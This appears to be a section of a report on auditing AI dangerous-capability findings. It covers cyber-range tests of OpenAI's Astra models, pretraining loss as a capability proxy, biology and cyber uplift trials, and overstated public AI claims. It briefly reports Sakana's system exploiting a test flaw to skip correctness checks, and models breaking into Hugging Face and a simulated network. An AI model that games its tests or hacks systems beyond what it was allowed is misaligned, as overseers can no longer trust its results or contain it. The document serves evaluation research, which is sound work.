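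The institute still concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for the two Astra models. It judged that the models had met the part of the threshold about devising and carrying out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are some evidence for this conclusion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) describes Sol as the control model. Sol probably had the same extra access, and if so, that access was not enough by itself to defeat the network. But the comparison doesn't show whether the Astra models would have succeeded without the extra access. An end-to-end attack normally includes getting into the network, and the mistake made that stage easier. The test is therefore strong evidence that the Astra models can take over a hardened network from a foothold, but weaker evidence that they can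 break in from outside.

More runs of the same test would not answer the question. Twelve successes in a row imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78%, but only on a network with the same mistake. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version, which should answer it.

The simulated network also had no security staff watching it, so the test could not show whether the models would avoid detection. It was smaller than most company networks, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to search once inside. The institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", which is a fair description of what the models can do on that network but is less clearly true of an attack on a company with a well-staffed security team.

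The set-up error would not be enough to withdraw the Critical rating, because OpenAI had already made its finding about Astra in September and meeting either part of the threshold is sufficient. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, is more directly relevant to the part about finding unknown flaws, because Irregular tested the model on real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none in the top category, but it found and exploited several previously unknown flaws, some in widely used software. The UK test alone would probably lead a reviewer to overestimate how reliably the model can attack real systems, while Irregular's success rates alone might lead them to underestimate how dangerous it already is.

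### Too little elicitation, or too much

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable. In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues predicted in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* that by early 2026, general-purpose systems with little elicitation would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified and the best systems would score 87%. The gap between these forecasts gives an idea of how much scores depend on the tools and prompts around a model.

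Limits on attempts and tools can hide a trend. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures of AI capability but not on a fourth, which allowed models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent training had not focused on working under such tight limits. The UK institute likewise accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have defeated its network with more time, more computation or different prompts.

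Evaluators overstate a model's ability when they give it help that a real attacker would not have. For example, a task description may reveal which part of a program contains the flaw, or an expert may step in when the model gets stuck, so the result measures the model and the expert together. Controlled trials with human participants can measure that combination properly, unlike automated tests that include undisclosed help.

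Selecting the best of many attempts can greatly raise a model's score. A model that succeeds 10% of the time will succeed at least once in 20 attempts about 88% of the time. The right figure to use depends on whether the attacker can tell which attempt worked. A hacker usually finds out immediately, so 20 attempts may be realistic. A novice with 20 different laboratory protocols would have to try them one by one, perhaps for weeks. If an expert chose the best protocol during the test, the score would overstate what the novice could do.

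Auditors should also compare a test's budget with what a real attacker could spend. A result that took a million dollars of computation is weak evidence about what a lone criminal could do, although a government could afford it. This objection does not apply to the UK test, for which Thesis9 reports a median cost per success of about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Testing a model with its safeguards switched off is different, because a capability threshold concerns what the model can do, not what its safeguards allow. The UK results do overstate what an ordinary customer can get from the public version, but a company that points this out is arguing that it has remedied the danger, which is not a reason to correct the finding.

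### Pretraining loss as a stand-in for capability

An accurate measurement can still be a poor guide to danger. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers compare their models by pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text before later training turns it into an assistant. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that shared safety standards could draw on this figure. Developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, so loss could trigger a halt in training.

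Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Evaluators give the model a text and look up the probability that it assigned to each next token, meaning a word or part of a word. They take the natural logarithm of each probability, average the results and reverse the sign:

loss = −(1/N) × sum of ln(probability assigned to each actual token)

Here N is the number of tokens. The loss is also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that produced groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

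Loss has some advantages over exam questions. It keeps falling as models improve, whereas models eventually get nearly every exam question right. OpenAI also measures loss on code from its private codebase that it kept out of training, which reduces the risk of contamination.

The main problem is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply by Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI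 Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method that such scales use to combine many tests into one number.

Loss looks even worse as a proxy for capability when o3 is compared with another OpenAI model, GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score. If a regulator had tried to stop models as capable as o3 by setting a loss limit between the two, the rule would have halted GPT-4.5, the weaker model, and allowed o3. It would have produced both a false positive and a false negative without any contamination, cheating or scoring error, and measuring the losses again more carefully would not have changed the result.

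*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds similar mismatches elsewhere in OpenAI's data. GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which came out nearly three years earlier, and GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5.

The relationship between loss and capability also changes over time. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied 19 reasoning models whose weights are public. To rule out memorisation, he measured loss on text published after every model's training data ended. Among models with the same loss, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models improved overall. If this continued for two years, models just within a fixed limit would score about 14 points higher than when the regulator set it, and the limit would increasingly miss dangerous models. Ivanov is unsure whether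 the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

Losses are also hard to compare between companies because developers divide text into tokens differently. For example, a model with a loss of 0.80 per token and an average of four characters per token has a loss of 0.20 per character. A model with a loss of 0.90 and an average of five characters has a loss of 0.18 per character, so it predicts text better despite its higher loss per token. Ivanov corrected for this difference. Mowshowitz raises the concern that OpenAI's chart may not, although the company changed how it divides text when it built GPT-4o.

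Companies could also manipulate the figure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might have to read the company's training code and data to catch subtler ones. A company might also raise its measured loss innocently, for example by training the model to predict several tokens at once.

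Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on loss as one part of a larger set of rules. They think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared dataset for measuring loss, and that slowing progress would be worthwhile even with an imperfect measure. This is a reasonable argument for slowing progress in general, though it doesn't justify treating a low loss as proof of a dangerous capability. Regulators could use loss to decide which models need closer testing, but they should not base a threshold finding on it alone.

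### The 2026 acceleration in OpenAI's loss

It is also unclear how to interpret a sudden change in OpenAI's figures. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. METR's estimate ranges from four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

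The forecast depends heavily on which trend is used. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. At the recent rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months, but at the earlier rate it would take nearly three years.

One of several possible explanations comes from the LessWrong user gw (2026), who argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and caught up by training larger models. If so, the improvement is real, but the rate would not last.

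Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that it had only a small amount of text to test on. Ord also points out that newer models train on more code, which would help them on a test made of code. Ivanov found that the type of text made little difference for open models, which weakens the objection about code but does not address the small amount of test text.

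METR's researchers have since noticed that two broad capability indices show no matching acceleration. In a December 5 note, which METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports, they suggested that models differ in how well they use long outputs. Gains in that skill can raise test scores while loss barely changes, so capability may have improved steadily even when OpenAI's loss was almost flat.

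Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the difference is that OpenAI's curve was unusually flat beforehand, which fits gw's explanation. The two companies used different text, so their figures are not directly comparable.

If loss closely tracked capability, the broad indices should also have shown a sevenfold acceleration. They didn't, which is a good reason not to infer a sudden jump in danger from OpenAI's curve. But a broad index averages over many skills and can miss a jump in one of them. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the UK's simulated network, and GPT-6 Astra, released a few months later, succeeded in every run it completed.

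## Controlled trials of whether test scores carry over to real tasks

The tests audited so far mostly measure what a model can do by itself, but many thresholds, especially in biology, concern how much more a person can do with the model's help. The most direct way to measure that is to give the model to some people and not others, then compare their results.

### How an uplift trial works

In a randomized controlled trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model. Random assignment tends to balance talent and experience between the groups, so if more people in the model group finish the task, the model is the likely reason. The other group can normally use the internet, because the trial measures what the model adds to what anyone can already look up. If 20% finish with the model and 10% without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points, or a factor of 2. Luck can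 also produce a gap, so researchers report a confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. A result is null if that range includes the possibility of no effect.

A model can score very well on a written test and still give people little uplift. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR's (2026) essay on the laboratory trial described below. Experts write such questions and include the details that matter, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, and judge whether the model's answer is right. Some of the work also depends on tacit knowledge, skills that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words.

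Real tasks also require several steps in sequence. Suppose a novice has a 60% chance of completing the first step, 40% for the second and 25% for the third, which gives a 6% chance of completing all three. If a model raises the first figure to 80% and leaves the others unchanged, the overall chance rises only to 8%, although a test of the first step would show a large improvement.

### Trials of written plans and computer tasks

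Early biology trials asked people to write plans. In 2024, RAND, a research organisation, and OpenAI each published a trial in which some people could use a model and others had only the internet. Neither trial found a statistically significant difference between the groups. The models in those trials are now far out of date.

Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 contributed to the company's decision to apply AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. That is an uplift of 2.53 times. Every participant made at least one error serious enough to make the plan fail.

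Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was on the acceptable side, but close enough that Anthropic said it could not rule out ASL-3. This was sensible for such a small trial, because moving both averages to the edges of their margins gives ratios from about 1.3 to 6.3, a range that includes both thresholds.

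The upper threshold was also flawed, because the model group could not have reached it. The internet group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans from the model group would have given an uplift of only 4 times. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two averages, it was also out of reach, since the largest possible difference was 0.75. The trial could therefore fail to rule out that the model was dangerous, but it could hardly have shown that it was.

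Anthropic calls text-based trials much weaker proxies for real attacks. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examines whether company tests capture the danger. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) also describes a 2024 laboratory pilot in which the company saw no uplift. The pilot had only eight participants, and both groups did well on the fairly basic tasks, which left the model little room to help.

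Later trials used stronger models but still produced noisy results. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, people using that model in a virology planning trial made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. The newer Opus model may have been less helpful, but chance is at least as likely an explanation when the groups are small. Nobody produced a complete protocol with any of the models.

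*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 10 participants from non-scientific fields and 47 with scientific backgrounds on written questions and computer-based tasks. Its headline result was that models made novices 4.16 times as accurate. *Novice Uplift?*, a critique, points out that accuracy was only 5% without a model and 17% with one. A threshold stated as a ratio can therefore make a model look dangerous even when most of its users still fail.

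### The 2026 laboratory trial

The largest laboratory trial comes from the nonprofit Active Site. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They gave 76 participants the internet alone and 77 the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. For about the last two weeks, the models included GPT-5, which OpenAI had rated High in biology as a precaution. Participants worked with non-pathogenic materials and had stated goals but no instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know who was in which group.

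The main outcome was completing three core tasks that stand in for building a virus. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) succeeded. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

The secondary results were more favourable to the models. On the cell-growing task, 69% of people succeeded with models and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated an uplift of 1.42 times on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome, but it suggests a modest benefit rather than none.

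Many readers took the null result as proof that hands-on skill is the main barrier. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), written with colleagues from RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, checked this against the participants' chats and notebooks. In one task, people had to choose suitable materials and a method on a computer before starting the laboratory work. The original data suggested that 56 people in the model group had chosen the right materials and that only 12 of them succeeded. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable combination of materials and method in their last attempt. The success rate at the hands-on stage may therefore have been as high as 41%, not 21%.

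The models had often given wrong advice, but the 2026 models that Rodriguez and colleagues examined no longer make several of the same mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the people who chose wrongly might have failed in the laboratory anyway. Still, if bad advice caused the failures, the next model may remove that obstacle, whereas a lack of hands-on skill could hold people back for years.

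### What a null result can show

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish, and about 150 people would have given them 90% power to detect that difference. But only 6.6% of the internet group finished.

Suppose that models really double the chance of finishing, from 6.6% to 13.2%. The standard error, which measures how far luck typically moves the observed difference, is

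√(0.066 × 0.934 / 76 + 0.132 × 0.868 / 77) ≈ 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points

The researchers tested only for an improvement, at the usual 5% level, so the observed difference has to exceed about 1.645 standard errors, or 7.9 points, to be significant. The true difference is only 6.6 points, so the trial has about a 39% chance of detecting the doubling. Hong and colleagues made a similar calculation with odds instead of rates and found a power of 36% for a doubling and 73% for a tripling.

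The same method shows how much a null result should reassure a reviewer. We calculated the last column below by starting from the 49% probability in the earlier worked example and taking "having the capability" to mean an effect of the size in that row.

| True effect on the chance of finishing | Chance that the trial detects it | Probability of the capability after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (6.6% to 9.9%) | 18% | 45% |
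| 2 times (6.6% to 13.2%) | 39% | 38% |
| 3 times (6.6% to 19.7%) | 79% | 17% |

Unless the dangerous effect is very large, a null result from this trial is much weaker evidence than the negative retest in the earlier example, which lowered the probability to 9%. The actual counts are somewhat more reassuring than a null result alone, because the model group did slightly worse. They are about 2.6 times as likely if the model has no effect as if it doubles the success rate (using the underlying rate that best fits each hypothesis), which would lower the probability from 49% to about 27%. The trial would have needed about 250 people in each group to detect a doubling with 80% power.

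A null result is more useful when someone has set a limit on acceptable uplift beforehand. The confidence interval in the laboratory trial excludes uplifts above 2.62 times, and Anthropic considered up to 2.8 times acceptable. The model group had access to Opus 4, so the trial is some evidence that Opus 4 was not dangerous in novices' hands. But Anthropic's figure refers to the whole path to a weapon, while participants in the trial got a working laboratory and practised separate parts of a shorter process. The margin between 2.62 and 2.8 is also too small to rely on.

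In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the trial's outcome. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would succeed without models and 27% with them. The 17 virologists in the group were the least accurate, predicting 30% without models and 40% with them. After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. This change seems about right, since the result was surprising but the trial was too small to justify a larger one.

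### When people refuse to work without the model

METR's study *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) had sixteen experienced developers complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well. It randomized tasks instead of people, allowing AI tools for some tasks and forbidding them for others. The developers expected the tools to cut their time by 24%, but the tools made them 19% slower. Afterwards they still believed that the tools had made them 20% faster, which shows that users' impressions cannot substitute for a trial.

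One trial's result may not apply to other workers or tools either. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) found that AI significantly shortened the time 96 Google engineers spent on a complex task. The two results may both be right, because the developers and tools were different.

METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these estimates:

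| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, 10 from the original trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the new estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. The developers and tasks that would have shown the largest benefit were often missing, so METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than estimated.

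This bias is likely to grow as models improve and people depend on them more. The laboratory trial was less vulnerable to it because Hong and colleagues randomized people and counted anyone who dropped out as a failure. A reviewer who is shown a null result should ask who refused to take part and which tasks were left out of the trial.

### How quickly null results go out of date

The clearest example is a cybersecurity trial that the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND to test whether AI helps less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 157 people who took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Most of the estimated effects were not statistically significant. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage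 points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

RAND published the results on May 28, 2026. Four weeks later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported a test of the same challenges on Claude Code, an agent that can carry out tasks itself, running Anthropic's 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts with no real cybersecurity knowledge and intervened only when processes stalled. This was not a randomized trial, but one was hardly needed, because people using a 2025 chatbot had almost always failed the harder challenges after eight hours.

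About eight months separated the August 2025 chatbots from the April 2026 agents, and a trial can take longer than that to organise and publish. According to METR, the laboratory trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out during it. METR's essay proposes running such trials about every six months to check the quicker tests that companies use for each release. It limits the proposal to releases that a company can reverse, since a trial may reveal a danger only after people have started using the model.

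A halted model does not improve while the trial is running, so a null result for that exact model stays relevant longer than one for "AI" in general. The result can still become outdated if better tools become available or people learn to use the model more skilfully, and the company has to bear the loss from the delay. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which reports interviews with 16 people experienced in such trials, describes shared task libraries and reusable testing systems as partial solutions. These would help most if someone built them before a halt began.

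### Do the trials show that the tests overstated the danger?

By mid-2025, models were beating experts on biology tests, yet novices with those models were no more likely to complete the core laboratory tasks than novices without them. Experts had predicted a substantial benefit, and a real attack would have been harder than the trial. One interpretation is that a threshold finding based mainly on written tests deserves considerable doubt, because test scores may not carry over to real tasks, just as a cancer finding in rats may not carry over to people.

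The other reading is that the trials understated the risk. Participants had only four hours of training in using models, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although pictures can help in diagnosing a failed experiment. In RAND's cyber trial, half of the people with AI met refusals, so the trial measured a product with its safeguards partly on. Novices may also be the wrong people to study, because a trained biologist can ask better questions and catch more of a model's mistakes. (The training argument has a weakness, as people who used the models more in the laboratory trial were not more likely to succeed at growing cells.)

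The UK's AI Security Institute is also more worried than the null result would suggest. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the institute's conclusion that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a model. This doesn't show that they succeed more often than people with only the internet, since some of Active Site's novices succeeded without a model.

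The sceptics are right that written tests overstated how much models from mid-2025 helped novices. But it would be a mistake to assume that the tests overstate the help from a late-2026 model by as much. The cyber challenges went from nearly impossible to easy in about eight months, and some of the biology models' errors in the laboratory trial were bad advice that newer models have corrected.

An authority asked to withdraw a finding because of a trial should therefore insist that the trial used the halted model itself, with its safeguards off and with people who had practised using it. The organisers should also have stated in advance how much uplift would count as dangerous. If the whole confidence interval for the uplift lies well below that level, the trial is good evidence for a correction, but only for the kind of user and task it tested. If the interval includes that level, the trial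 has not ruled out dangerous uplift, even if the measured uplift was zero.

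## Publicized AI capability claims later judged overstated

Companies and researchers also announce AI capabilities in posts, preprints and press releases. Few of these announcements lead to a halt, and most go through much less review than a threshold finding. But official threshold findings are still rare, so public claims are a better record of how people discover mistakes about AI capabilities and how long corrections take.

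### Four overstated claims

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and made progress on eleven more. Some of the problems had been open for decades. Thomas Bloom, a specialist who runs a website listing them, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers that he had missed. OpenAI's researchers deleted or revised their posts within about two days. Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash* notes that Terence Tao and other mathematicians still saw the episode as a sign of AI's usefulness.

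As with memorised answers, how much this error matters depends on the threshold. A model that only retrieved a published attack would not meet the part of OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity that requires "novel" strategies, but retrieved instructions could still help a novice.

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, announced in February 2025 that its AI CUDA Engineer could write code for Nvidia chips that ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard versions. Users who ran the published code got very different results, and one program listed as 150 times faster ran three times slower. Within about two days, Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the test that let some programs avoid the correctness check. The company tightened the test and began revising its results. The system could still write working code and speed some of it up, though by much less than Sakana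 had advertised.

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, an April 2025 working paper by researchers at MIT's business school and the security company Safe Security, attributed about 80% of 2,800 ransomware attacks to criminals using AI. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) In late October, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the paper gave no evidence for its claim that almost every major ransomware group used AI. MIT took the paper down within days and said a new version would follow. Criminals do use AI, for example to write phishing messages, but the paper gave no sound estimate of how often.

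The fourth case is much larger but involves a much smaller error. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them less than 24 hours later because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one manuscript, and two others depended on the same construction. OpenAI revised 14 more, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). The other manuscripts stayed up.

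"Overstated" is slightly harsh for this last case, because OpenAI warned that it had not verified all the manuscripts to the same standard and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*).

| Claim | Cause of the error | Who exposed it | Time from claim to correction | Form of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 solved open Erdős problems | Misread result: retrieval taken for discovery | Keeper of the problem list | About two days | Deleted and revised posts |
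| AI CUDA Engineer's speed gains | Faulty test that the system exploited | Users who ran the code | About two days | Public explanation, revised results |
| AI behind 80% of ransomware | Classification without evidence | Outside security researchers | About six months | Paper taken down for revision |
| Three of 722 mathematics manuscripts | Error in the reasoning | OpenAI announced it | Under 24 hours | Withdrawal with explanations |

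The ransomware paper took six months to correct, far longer than the others, but nearly all of that time passed before a prominent critic looked at it. After that, MIT responded and the paper was down within days. Similarly, a wrongful halt could stay in force for months, even under an authority that reviews complaints quickly, if nobody with the right expertise examines the evidence. Scheduling an outside review when the halt begins would help.

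The withdrawn manuscripts also show how one error can spread. If evaluators rate a new model partly by comparing it with an earlier one, a mistake about the earlier model may undermine both ratings. Anyone who withdraws a threshold finding should therefore check which other findings rely on it.

### What outsiders could check

People could find the first three errors without access to the AI system. A mathematician could look up the old papers, and a programmer with the right chip could time Sakana's code. Security researchers could see that the ransomware paper lacked evidence, but they could not work out the correct percentage without the underlying data. Anyone who could follow the proof could see the sign error.

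It is harder for outsiders to find out how often a system succeeds. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced solutions to ten long-open problems. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company reported spending less than $2,000 on each solution, but not how many problems it had spent that much on without solving. Only OpenAI could supply that number. It disclosed more about the October manuscripts. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. This implies a success rate of roughly 9%, although some of the results are only partial progress.

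Checking takes a lot of work even when everything is public. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) found OpenAI's write-ups sometimes hard to understand and incompletely cited, and in *oai-math-revised* they invited mathematicians to help improve them. Another group of mathematicians objected to the release itself, saying that nobody in the field had asked for the work and that publishing more than 700 documents at once was a display of power.

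Computer checking removes much of this burden. Several of OpenAI's results come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, explains that Lean guarantees a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but a person still has to confirm that this statement is the original conjecture. Similarly, a model can pass a capability test that relies on a poor proxy without having the capability.

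A threshold finding is usually harder to check than any of these claims because the evidence may include a working cyberattack or a biological protocol, which the company cannot safely publish. Only a few people can then see the evidence, and most of them work for the company, so a mistake that people online would find in two days could last much longer. Giving outside experts confidential access would reduce this problem, especially if they could run the halted model as well as read the results.

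### The Gebru and Bender critique

Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, think exaggeration about AI is routine. They published *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* in MIT Technology Review in September 2026. The version in the magazine's Japanese edition, *主張：「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, lists the summer's main stories. Anthropic had said its Claude Mythos model was better than most security experts at finding software flaws. OpenAI had disclosed that its models hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Anthropic and Meta had then reported similar incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced mathematical breakthroughs.

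Gebru and Bender argue that claims about OpenAI's hacking incidents and mathematical results looked less impressive once specialists examined them. InternetUA's *Авторки MIT Technology Review закликали критично оцінювати заяви про ШІ* (2026) reports that security experts blamed the hacking incidents on OpenAI's failure to follow basic security practices. It also reports that mathematicians who were at first impressed by OpenAI's results later found them less original than they had seemed, and some accused the company of plagiarism. One of them, Tristan Buckmaster, suggested that OpenAI had improperly borrowed from other people's work. OpenAI denies having seen the work in question, as Live Science reported that month. Gebru and Bender also object to phrases such as "rogue model" because they think these make the software sound powerful and draw attention away from the company responsible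 for it. They want policymakers to listen to independent experts instead of press releases.

Much of this critique is right, and the Erdős and Sakana cases support it. But it mixes doubts about capability with doubts about originality and blame. If OpenAI's poor security let a model break into Hugging Face, the company is at fault, but the model still broke in. A proof that borrows its main idea can also be correct. A reviewer could accept everything the security experts said about OpenAI's negligence and still have little reason to withdraw a finding that the model is good at hacking.

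In contrast, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), published in The Nation eight days before the article, argued that the summer's reports were a reason to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. News reports can also be exaggerated, so tests by people outside the companies are a better reply to Gebru and Bender. Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute tested the Astra models, and even allowing for the institute's set-up error, their results make it very hard to maintain that the hacking ability is mostly marketing.

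Gebru and Bender also note that programming and mathematics are convenient subjects for tuning a model, because developers can check whether its answers are right. Success there may not carry over to work with slower or less certain feedback. This is a good reason to doubt that a model that proves theorems can also guide a novice through a laboratory procedure. It is a much weaker reason to doubt cyber findings, since a developer can automatically check whether an attack works.

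The commercial incentive to exaggerate is also less simple for thresholds than for mathematics. A company that exaggerates a proof gains publicity with little downside, whereas one that exaggerates a dangerous capability may gain publicity but may also have to stop work on the model.

### Claims that later became true

People who laughed at the Erdős claim about GPT-5 in October 2025 were right that it was overstated. Some may also have concluded that language models could only look up mathematics, which was shown to be wrong in less than a year.

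OpenAI was more careful in its next attempts. In February 2026 it ran an internal model on ten research-level problems that experts had set as a challenge, and warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Later that year, another of its models disproved an Erdős conjecture about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane. Erdős conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n, to at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. OpenAI reports that its model constructed arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for a fixed δ above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. Mathematicians have since built on the work, including Bloom, Sawin and colleagues in a paper on a different conjecture.

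eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* brought up the 2025 backlash as a reason for scrutinising the new claim. Scrutiny was reasonable, but the earlier mistake was poor evidence about the new result, which came from a different model and which experts could check for themselves. The ten results in August followed, on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade, and then the 722 manuscripts in October. Within a year, OpenAI had gone from withdrawing a claim to have solved open problems to solving them in large numbers.

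This does not make the 2025 claim true, because Weil's claim was about GPT-5, and GPT-5 had not solved the problems. Similarly, if a company wrongly halted one model and its successor turns out to be dangerous, the company was still wrong about the first model, and the authority should correct the record. The withdrawal of the finding should name the model and version it covers and should not imply anything about the next one.

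If an authority takes six months to correct a finding, about as long as the ransomware paper stood, the developer may by then have a new model with the capability that the old one lacked. The correction could then mislead people into relaxing just as the danger becomes real, unless the authority also publishes the newer model's results.

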